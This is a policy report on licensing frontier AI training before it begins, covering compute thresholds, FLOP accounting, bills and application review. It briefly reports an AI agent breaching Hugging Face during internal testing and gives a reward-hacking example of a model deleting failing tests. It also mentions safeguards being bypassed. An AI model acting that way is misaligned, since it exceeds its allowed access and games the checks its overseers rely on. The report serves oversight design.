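# Licensing AI Development Before Training, Compared with Monitoring and Evaluation

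## How AI models are built and where regulators can step in

A training licence, which some writers call a pre-development licence, is a permission that an AI developer must obtain from a public authority before it starts a covered training run. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how the model responds. The proposal concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Only a few companies can afford to build them. Governments can also supervise these companies by monitoring a training run in progress, testing the finished model before release, or responding to problems once people are using it. The way developers make the models affects what a regulator can learn or prevent with each approach.

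### From plan to product

The developer first decides how large a model to train and reserves the chips, often months ahead. Three of its decisions make up the planned inputs, the main thing a licensing authority would have to look at.

- Computing power, or compute, is the total amount of arithmetic in the run, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes them about 96 days.
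- Data is the material the model learns from. A plan might specify 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, books and computer code, minus any papers on making viruses spread more easily.
- The training method is the procedure that turns the data into weights. For example, the developer may first have the model predict the next token of ordinary text, and later reward it for writing programs that pass automatic tests.

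Before committing to the full plan, the developer trains much smaller models to compare recipes and extrapolates from the results. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, reports that a model's overall error rate on its training task tends to fall smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. Larger language models have rather suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic or answer questions in Farsi, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Developers can therefore use trial runs to predict the big model's error rate much better than its abilities.

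The main training run then takes weeks or months. The weights start as random numbers. The model predicts the next token, the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. They protect against hardware failures, and evaluators can test them.

The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it through post-training, which covers all training after this first general phase. Post-training includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Some post-training gives the model tools such as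 a web browser or a command line, so it can act on other computer systems during training.

Next, staff use the model inside the company, before or without any public release. A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a chatbot or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Either way, the model's abilities can change after release as customers fine-tune it, the developer ships updates, and users find better ways to prompt it. For example, Anderljung and colleagues mention that users of already released models discovered they could get better answers by telling a model to reason step by step.

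### Four oversight points

An oversight point is a stage in an AI system's life at which an outside body can inspect the system and, in some schemes, stop it. *Before training* covers planning and trial runs. *During training* covers the main run and post-training. *Before release* begins once the model is finished and lasts through internal use, and *after release* covers everything later, including updates. Avin's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* divides the stages differently, separating training for broad competence from later specialisation, which suits a regulator that wants to treat the main run and post-training differently.

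| Oversight point | Evidence that exists | Harm that could already have happened | What the developer or regulator can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned inputs, trial-run results, security arrangements, the record of earlier models | None from this model | Everything, at the price of delay and idle chips |
| During training | The same, plus checkpoints, error rates, logs of compute use and incidents | Theft of a checkpoint; damage by a model that has tools | They can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or delete the weights; the money is gone |
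| Before release | The finished model, test results, records of internal use | Theft or leak of the weights; damage during testing or internal use | They can withhold, retrain or restrict the model, but cannot recover stolen copies |
| After release | Real use, incident reports, abilities that users discover | Misuse and accidents on a large scale | They can suspend or patch a hosted model, but cannot recall published weights |

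AI development has already caused harm before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

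Once a model's weights have leaked, neither the developer nor a government can do much about the copies. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites.

### Notification, registration, licensing and orders

People use "licensing" for quite different legal instruments. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the authority does not respond.

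Under a notification rule, the developer informs the authority and can carry on without waiting for a reply. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a similar rule when it urged the UK government to work towards mandatory reporting by companies that train models above a compute threshold.

Registration puts the developer on an official list, usually with continuing duties attached. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that they must register through a state portal by 1 January 2027. The state then knows which developers to monitor, but they do not need its permission to train a model.

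Under a licensing regime, an activity is unlawful until the authority approves it, so a developer that has received no answer must wait. The authority can attach conditions to a licence and can later revoke it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a government could license either the activity or the entity. A training licence covers an activity, while the charters proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal would cover entities. Any AI company valued at $1 billion or above would need a charter from Congress before it could do business, and would have to renew it every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). One project may also need several licences. An article in Lawfare sketches a scheme in which Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI would apply once to train a model there and again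 to deploy it. The campaign group ControlAI likewise proposes separate licences for training, for large computing facilities and for applications.

Regulators can base approval on tests of the finished model. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations to deploy their models. But according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would also let a developer deploy if the government missed its deadline. This makes the bill a good deal weaker than a licence, and anyone drafting a licensing law also has to decide whether a missed deadline allows the developer to proceed.

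Unlike all of these, an emergency order stops or restricts a lawful activity that is already under way, in response to an imminent danger. The US government did something close to this in June 2026, when it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users on 12 June, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Mythos 5 stayed limited for organisations outside the US.

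Proposals differ widely on who may issue such an order and what it may cover. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, so it is doubtful whether it would apply to a case like the Hugging Face breach. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A blueprint from the advocacy group ARI would also rely on the courts but would allow orders against development and internal use as well as public use.

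### Licensing something that does not exist yet

Most licences let an official examine what is being licensed. A drug regulator, for example, reads the results of the drug's trials, and Anderljung and colleagues compare a licence to deploy a model with this kind of approval. They concede that approval at the development stage is less common, but offer two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under special restrictions. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

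Both precedents support the idea that research can be risky enough to need permission, but neither goes quite as far as a training licence. An inspector can examine an experimental aircraft, and biologists know a lot about the listed pathogens. When a developer applies for a training licence, the model's weights do not exist yet, so nobody can test them. The official must decide from the planned inputs, some trial runs and whatever is known about the developer's earlier models.

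The official can judge the developer more directly than a model that has not yet been trained. The licence conditions that Anderljung and colleagues suggest (protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run) all concern the company's conduct, and none requires the authority to know what the model will be able to do. Refusing a licence because the future model would be too dangerous would require a forecast, and the evidence on sudden jumps in ability gives some reason to doubt such forecasts.

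### The proposal of 2023

The idea of licensing AI development reached a wide audience in 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

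Between those two events, Anderljung and colleagues published a white paper that separated licences to deploy from licences to develop. They treat the deployment licence as the more familiar of the two and add the development licence as a possible complement, for several reasons. Thieves can steal a model, or insiders can leak it, before it is deployed. Developers use models internally and show them to paid testers well before a wide release, so the line between development and deployment is blurry. Some models may never reach the public, because the developer uses them to create intellectual property and sells that instead. Overseeing development would also let the regulator see more of what is going on, which would help it keep its rules up to date.

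The breach at Hugging Face strengthens the argument from internal use. But a training licence would have helped prevent the breach only if its conditions had covered how the developer contains agents during its own tests.

Testers can miss a dangerous capability in a finished model, and an official who has only a plan is even more likely to miss it. This weakens a related argument in CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, which holds that testing before deployment is necessary but not sufficient, partly because dangerous capabilities may emerge only afterwards, and concludes that policymakers should explore rules for the phase before development. The case for acting early therefore has to rest on theft, internal use and the developer's conduct.

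The white paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarized the paper in *Frontier AI Regulation* and left open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at that time. They also acknowledged that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and said it was healthy for readers to suspect bias. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a later shift in Washington, with the federal government actively opposing attempts by US states to regulate frontier AI.

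### The law in December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a licence to train a frontier model. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One section of the order sets up a voluntary review of certain models before release and states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing new models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets it the same way. The clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

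State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam's *United States*, an overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress and reports that none would make a developer apply for permission before training.

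- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to his press release on Targeted News Service, would create what Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Its approval requirement attaches to release.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), which explains the July version, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model above a compute threshold or has begun to, so starting a run is what brings a company under the law.
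- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes nearest to control before training. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to keep within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models".

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government is likely to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

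*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes regulation in the EU and the UK as of mid-2024. The EU's AI Act already required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties do not include getting permission before training a model. For the UK, the paper lists a policy paper, a government institute for AI safety and an international summit, but no licence. Both accounts predate two years of fast change, so a drafter in Brussels or London should check the current texts. The paper does not list China among the jurisdictions starting to regulate frontier AI, but this omission is not evidence about whether Chinese law requires a licence before training.

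## Deciding which projects need a licence before training

A licensing law has to tell developers which projects need permission before they begin. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a licence is required, mainly because it is practical. Once a developer has booked its chips and chosen its data, it can estimate the training computation with simple arithmetic, and an official can check the calculation. Computation is at best a rough proxy for danger, but it can be estimated before training begins.

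### Estimating the size of a run

The usual rule of thumb comes from Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C = 6ND

C is the total number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (or weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. In models that use only part of the network for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

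An example project trains a model with 10¹² active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The main run takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer expects post-training to take another 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁶. On the 30,000 chips from the first section, the whole project would take about 145 days.

The post-training figure is the less certain of the two. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that people in the field once put post-training at around 1 percent of total training compute. By mid-2025 industry observers were guessing 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to grow. Post-training compute can determine whether the law covers a project. If the example developer used 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens instead, its main run would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁶, and post-training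 would push the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The example project would not pass 10²⁶ FLOP until about day 96. A law that requires a licence before training therefore has to refer to the planned total, and it needs a rule for a developer that plans a smaller run and decides partway through to extend it.

### The thresholds on offer

Two American bills set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the first, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025 (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The second is the FRONTIER Act, in its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The proposal by the campaign group ControlAI in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* starts at 10²⁵, as does the EU's AI Act.

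| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What the developer must do | Who can move the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | Join a federal testing programme and comply with it before deployment | The Energy Secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress must approve it by joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, with further duties for bigger companies | A Commerce Department official, but only upwards |
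| ControlAI's training licence | 10²⁵ | Obtain a licence before training | A board of experts inside the new regulator |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk | The Commission, in either direction |

Only ControlAI's proposal would make a developer wait for permission to train. The group's separate licence for data centres would start at 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 250 of the chips in the example would reach that speed, and they would need more than three years to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The data centre licence would therefore cover many sites too small to host a covered project alone, which makes it harder for a developer to split a project across several sites.

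The EU's duty to notify can arise before training starts, but it does not delay training. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer with a settled plan for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP already knows that its model will meet the threshold, so the two weeks can begin before the run does. But the developer could also legally settle its plan on Monday, start training on Tuesday and notify the Commission the following week. To turn the duty into a training licence, the EU would have to require notification before the run starts and forbid the developer to start until it receives an answer.

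### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep getting the same results with less computation by using better network designs, cleaner data and better training methods. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a result that takes C FLOP today will take C/gᵗ after t years.

The example project's main run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 chips. If the compute needed to match its result falls to a third each year, another developer could match it two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 3,300 chips running for the same time. If it falls to a sixth each year, the developer would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 830 chips. Neither later run would need a licence under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a threshold of 10²⁵, the first would still need one, narrowly, but the second would not.

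Nobody knows the true rate very well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95 percent interval runs from five months to 14, or from 5.3-fold a year down to 1.8-fold. This range alone means that matching the example run two years later could take anywhere from 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training.

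Estimates from 2025 did not narrow the range. In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found much less progress for small models. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, added estimates from the literature for others, and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, whereas the earlier work implied 22,000-fold. They concluded that most of the difference came from changes that improve efficiency more in larger models, above all the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer design behind today's language models. They estimated that efficiency at small scale improved by only about 1.5-fold a year. A sixfold rate is therefore better treated as a fast case to plan for than as a forecast. Still,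 even the slower rates would bring the example run below 10²⁶ within six months.

A threshold can also become too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of a given size, so a threshold meant for a handful of frontier projects starts to cover ordinary ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this as the most common criticism of the threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. Its drafters responded by adding a second condition, that the training computation must cost at least $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the example's chips, and at $1 it would buy twice as much. The amount of compute needed to meet the cost condition therefore rises as prices fall. This exempts the ordinary projects, but it makes the law even more likely to miss an efficient and dangerous one.

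The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these two problems. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and must review it at least every two years to decide whether an increase is warranted. The text gives the official no power to lower it, so only an act of Congress could do that. This is odd, because the same provision requires the official to set the threshold where it best captures dangerous models and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post from a group called Canary that was preparing comments for the sponsors, asks them to change the provision so that officials can lower the threshold.

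The sponsors may still do so. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She published a summary of the changes on 19 November, but a week later she had not released the new bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What goes into the total

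If the law sets a compute threshold, the law or its regulations also have to define which computation the developer must count towards it. That choice can change the total by a factor of ten or more.

Repeated fine-tuning is the simplest case. The FRONTIER Act's definition adds the compute used in the original run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A model that begins at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the threshold with its first large update. This causes little trouble under a reporting law, but under a training licence the developer would need permission to update a product that people already use.

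Deciding which projects need a licence is harder when somebody other than the original developer does the fine-tuning. Suppose the example developer publishes its model's weights, and a university adapts the model with 10²² FLOP, about five weeks' work for eight chips. If the original run counts, the university's model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP and the university might need a licence. If it does not count, several nominally separate companies could split a large project and each stay below the licensing threshold. The FRONTIER Act's wording does not clearly settle whether the original run counts. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a workable compromise. Under them, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the example project, that threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵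 FLOP.

Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose the finished example model writes 10¹³ tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a student model with 10¹¹ parameters. Three totals are defensible:

- The student's own training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Producing text costs about two operations per weight per token, so writing the training material took another 2 × 10²⁵. Together that makes 2.6 × 10²⁵.
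- With the large model's own training included, the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁶.

The student model falls below both thresholds on the first count, between them on the second and above both on the third. A recital of the EU's AI Act explicitly includes synthetic data generation, which supports the second count. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention it. Counting the large model's own training would close the loophole, but a literal reading of that rule would also cover any small model whose training data included a few pages from a chatbot.

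Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what happens if a covered model discovers a much more efficient network design and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. They also ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a crash forces it to repeat part of a run, and whether failed experiments count. The last two questions would matter for a project at 9.8 × 10²⁵, but not much for one at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Companies near the threshold would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them below it, and regulators would have to audit their records to check. If American states each adopted a threshold, they might also answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

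The computation that a model uses after training may be the hardest item to deal with. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before answering, and it did better when it could reason for longer. If the example model writes a million tokens of reasoning on a question instead of a thousand, it uses 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 2 × 10¹⁵, but its training total stays the same. OpenAI also released o1-mini alongside o1, a far smaller model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also point out that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models together, and they see no reason to assume that this is safer than running one large model.

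Adding all later use to the total would not help much, because the total would then reflect how popular a model was. Once customers had generated 10¹⁴ tokens with the example model, their use would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than its training. It makes more sense to count use only where the developer uses the results to update the weights, although that distinction will become less clear if models begin to learn continuously from their users.

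### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this arithmetic by regulating the developer. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending makes the rule usable before training, since it would cover a new company with a large budget before the company had produced anything.

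Supporters of basing the licence requirement on a company's research spending, rather than on the features of each model, give several reasons. The leading companies change more slowly than their models do, and legislators can understand a research budget more easily than a training recipe. A high spending threshold exempts small firms and lets the regulator focus its limited attention on the few companies that matter. Some dangers also arise from how a company operates rather than from any single model. For example, a company might guard a valuable algorithm poorly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine two models that are harmless separately. Supporters compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something the bank does, and contrast both with drug makers, whose products do not change after they are shipped.

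The comparison with banks is persuasive for rules about conduct but less helpful for a training licence, because it does not identify which runs need one. A large developer starts a great many runs, most of them tiny, and requiring official approval for each would be unreasonable. The law could license the company once, but that licence would be a charter rather than permission to train a particular model. It could also add a compute threshold, but this would bring back the problems of counting compute, though for fewer firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what duties should follow from their trigger and do not reject rules about models altogether.

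The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its basic duties apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Two higher tiers depend on the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and it must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion, and an independent organisation must also assess it continuously. Canary counts roughly five companies in the top tier. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a similar Utah bill that failed in 2026. It would have applied above 10²⁶ operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least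 $500 million a year.

Revenue is a poor test for work that happens before there is a product. An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, used revenue to decide who counted as a frontier developer, and Canary objected that a rich laboratory with no sales could train frontier models and have no duties under the draft. It gave the example of SSI, which it said was worth $32 billion at last report. The FRONTIER Act fixed this only for the basic duties. Its two higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion.

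Other proposals apply too late or are less clear about whom they cover. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That test may be acceptable in a bill about shutdowns, but it would not work for a training licence because an untrained system has no revenue. Representative Jayapal's charter proposal would cover a laboratory without sales because it uses a company's value instead. However, Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a retailer or a car maker with a large AI department would need a charter.

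### Which projects each trigger gets wrong

The table below compares the triggers by showing whether a licence requirement based on each one would apply to particular projects. The "established developer" has billions of dollars in both revenue and research spending.

| Project | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP and a "large" developer | Developer spends over $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
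| The example project, at an established developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The example project, at a laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same result two years later with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a start-up that spends $300 million a year | Yes | No | No | No |
| The student model at an established developer, counting only its own 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |
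| A small translation model of 10²² FLOP, at an established developer | No | No | No | Yes |

The start-up in the third row is the hard case because its model can do what the frontier model did two years earlier, but only the lower compute threshold requires a licence for it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, even that threshold would miss it. The spending trigger has the opposite problem in the last row, where it requires a licence for a model that nobody worries about.

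The lower threshold also has a drawback. The 30,000 chips in the example could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten days, so a well-equipped company might cross that threshold several times in three months with models well behind the frontier. The definition of a covered model also matters. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. This would rightly exclude a giant weather model, but it would also exclude a specialised biology model trained on gene sequences, which might be more of a worry.

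For a licence tied to a particular training run, a threshold on planned computation is hard to avoid, and company size works better as a supplement. The law could require a licence for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and only advance notice for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, with a short period in which the authority could ask for a full application. Companies above a spending line would also give notice of smaller runs that rely heavily on a frontier model's output. The authority should be able to lower the thresholds as well as raise them. It also needs some power to require an application for an individual project below them, much as the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The start-up in the third row would then at least have to give notice of its plan, but at the faster rate of progress the authority would have to find out about the project some other way.

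## Checking the planned compute, data, training method and security

Once the law covers a project, the developer must file an application and officials must judge it. The most detailed published design for this step is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for approving new types of aircraft. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, and developers would need approval at several stages, one of them before training.

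While still choosing a design, the developer first talks informally with the agency about which features and abilities it could later show to be safe. It then reports how much compute it plans to use, including for fine-tuning. It needs a Training Authorization if the planned compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. The agency could also review a project slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual architecture or unusual projected abilities.

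### What the developer files

The Training Authorization Application has five parts.

- **Model details.** The developer describes the full architecture, the training data and anything else that affects training or performance. It also explains where it plans to deploy the model, and it marks what it considers a trade secret.
- **Training timeline.** The developer gives the exact number of FLOP and a schedule for each stage, from the first general phase to reinforcement learning.
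- **Forecasts of ability at checkpoints.** The developer predicts how the model will score on particular tests at several points in the run. Each prediction comes with a tolerance range and the evidence behind it.
- **Safety measures.** These include frequent tests during the run and precautions suited to the predicted abilities. They must be working when training starts, and they need a buffer, so that they can still cope if the model turns out somewhat more capable than predicted.
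- **Sites and security.** The developer lists every place that will hold the model, the code or the credentials for reaching them. The agency can certify a data centre for one project, or in advance up to a certain security level, which could depend on how well-resourced an attacker the site can keep out.

The forecasts matter most, because the agency uses them to decide how strict the safety measures and security must be. A developer that predicts too high pays for protection it does not need, and one that predicts too low risks a pause when the model exceeds the forecast. But these incentives don't stop a developer from predicting a score of anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, which would almost never be wrong. *Certified Safe* accepts wide ranges for particularly novel models and expects the developer to narrow them during training. The agency could discourage vague forecasts by matching the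 precautions to the top of the range, so that vagueness would cost the developer money.

A review board decides on the application. Its members are independent machine-learning experts, the senior inspectors and officials assigned to the project, and any other consultants the board asks for. The board first decides how involved to be, based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and how soon the developer wants to release the model. It can inspect sites and demand information. If the board is not convinced that the forecasts are reasonable, the application will probably fail. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also means that the scheme works well only if the forecasts are accurate.

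The resulting authorisation fixes the final model details, the timeline, the breakdown of compute and the data centres the developer may use. It also records that the agency has verified the forecasts, the safety measures and the security procedures. The developer then notifies the agency and starts training.

*Certified Safe* suggests that a government could begin with approval before release and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. It mostly leaves the board to work out how to verify each answer, but a regulator would need a more definite way to check each planned input.

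### Compute

The authority would ask for the number and type of chips, their location, the speed the developer expects them to sustain, and the start and end dates. It could calculate the total compute from the size of the planned model and the amount of training text, and again from the chips and running time. For the example project, both calculations give 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the 30,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 145 days. If the two calculations disagree, the application contains a mistake or leaves something out.

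The developer supplies both sets of figures, however, so the official also needs records from somebody else, most obviously the cloud provider's contract. If the contract reserves 30,000 chips for 300 days, those chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same speed, about twice the declared total. The developer may need the extra capacity for experiments or for serving customers, but it should have to account for the difference. The site's power contract gives a rougher check. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 30,000 chips need 42 megawatts. An official can tell from the power contract whether the site could host the run, but not what the chips will compute.

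The sustained speed is partly a guess. If the chips can reach at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the developer is assuming they will average 40 percent of that maximum. Engineers who raised that share to 50 percent would get about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the same chips in 145 days. A licence should therefore cap total FLOP as well as list the chips and dates.

The authority could reasonably refuse a license if the developer will not explain spare capacity or let the provider release its records. It should also be suspicious if the listed site is too small for the declared run, because the developer may have a second, undisclosed site. The size of the compute total would be a weak reason for refusal on its own, because the threshold is only meant to identify projects that deserve a closer look.

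### Data

For the main run, the authority would ask the developer to list its data sources and the number of tokens from each, and to say what material it will remove and how. It would also ask how much of the text was written by other AI models, and which ones. For reinforcement learning, it would need to see the tasks and the graders (the programs or models that score the answers), because a badly designed task can reward the wrong behavior. For example, a model might earn full marks by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program.

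An official can compare the list with random samples of the data, provided that the authority draws them itself. Samples work well for checking that a supposed collection of court judgments really contains court judgments, but they are nearly useless for finding rare dangerous documents. Suppose the 20 trillion tokens come in 20 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose also that the raw collection contained 200,000 papers on making viruses spread more easily, and the developer's filter missed one in a hundred. Then 2,000 remain, or one document in 10 million. If a fraction p of the documents is dangerous, the chance that n random documents include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding even one, the official would need to sample about 30 million documents.

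An easier check is to test the filter. The authority mixes 1,000 papers of the forbidden kind into a copy of the data, without telling the developer which ones, and counts how many the filter removes. If it removes 990, the authority learns that the filter catches about 99% of such papers, which the random sample could not show. The result holds only for papers like the planted ones, so a filter that works well on English journal articles may still miss a Russian thesis.

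The authority would have good grounds to refuse a licence if the developer could not explain where a large share of the data came from, would not let the authority sample it, or planned to include dangerous material without suitable protection. The authority cannot expect a complete inventory, because developers keep writing reinforcement learning tasks after the main run has begun. For these later tasks, the licence has to set rules about what the developer may add and when it must ask first.

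### Training method and security

The questions about method concern the architecture, the goal and the tools. An unusual architecture deserves attention because experience with earlier models may no longer apply. For example, many safety plans rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out in words, which would not work if the model reasoned in long lists of numbers instead. The FAA adds special conditions to its normal rules for unusual aircraft, and *Certified Safe* reports that the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. The paper proposes special conditions for approving finished models, but they would suit a training licence just as well.

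The training goal is whatever the software rewards. A developer might reward the model for passing automatic tests at the end of an eight-hour programming task, or for the profit it makes by running an online shop for a year. Officials can compare the developer's description of the training with its code and configuration files, rerun a small trial, and scan the network to see which services the model could reach.

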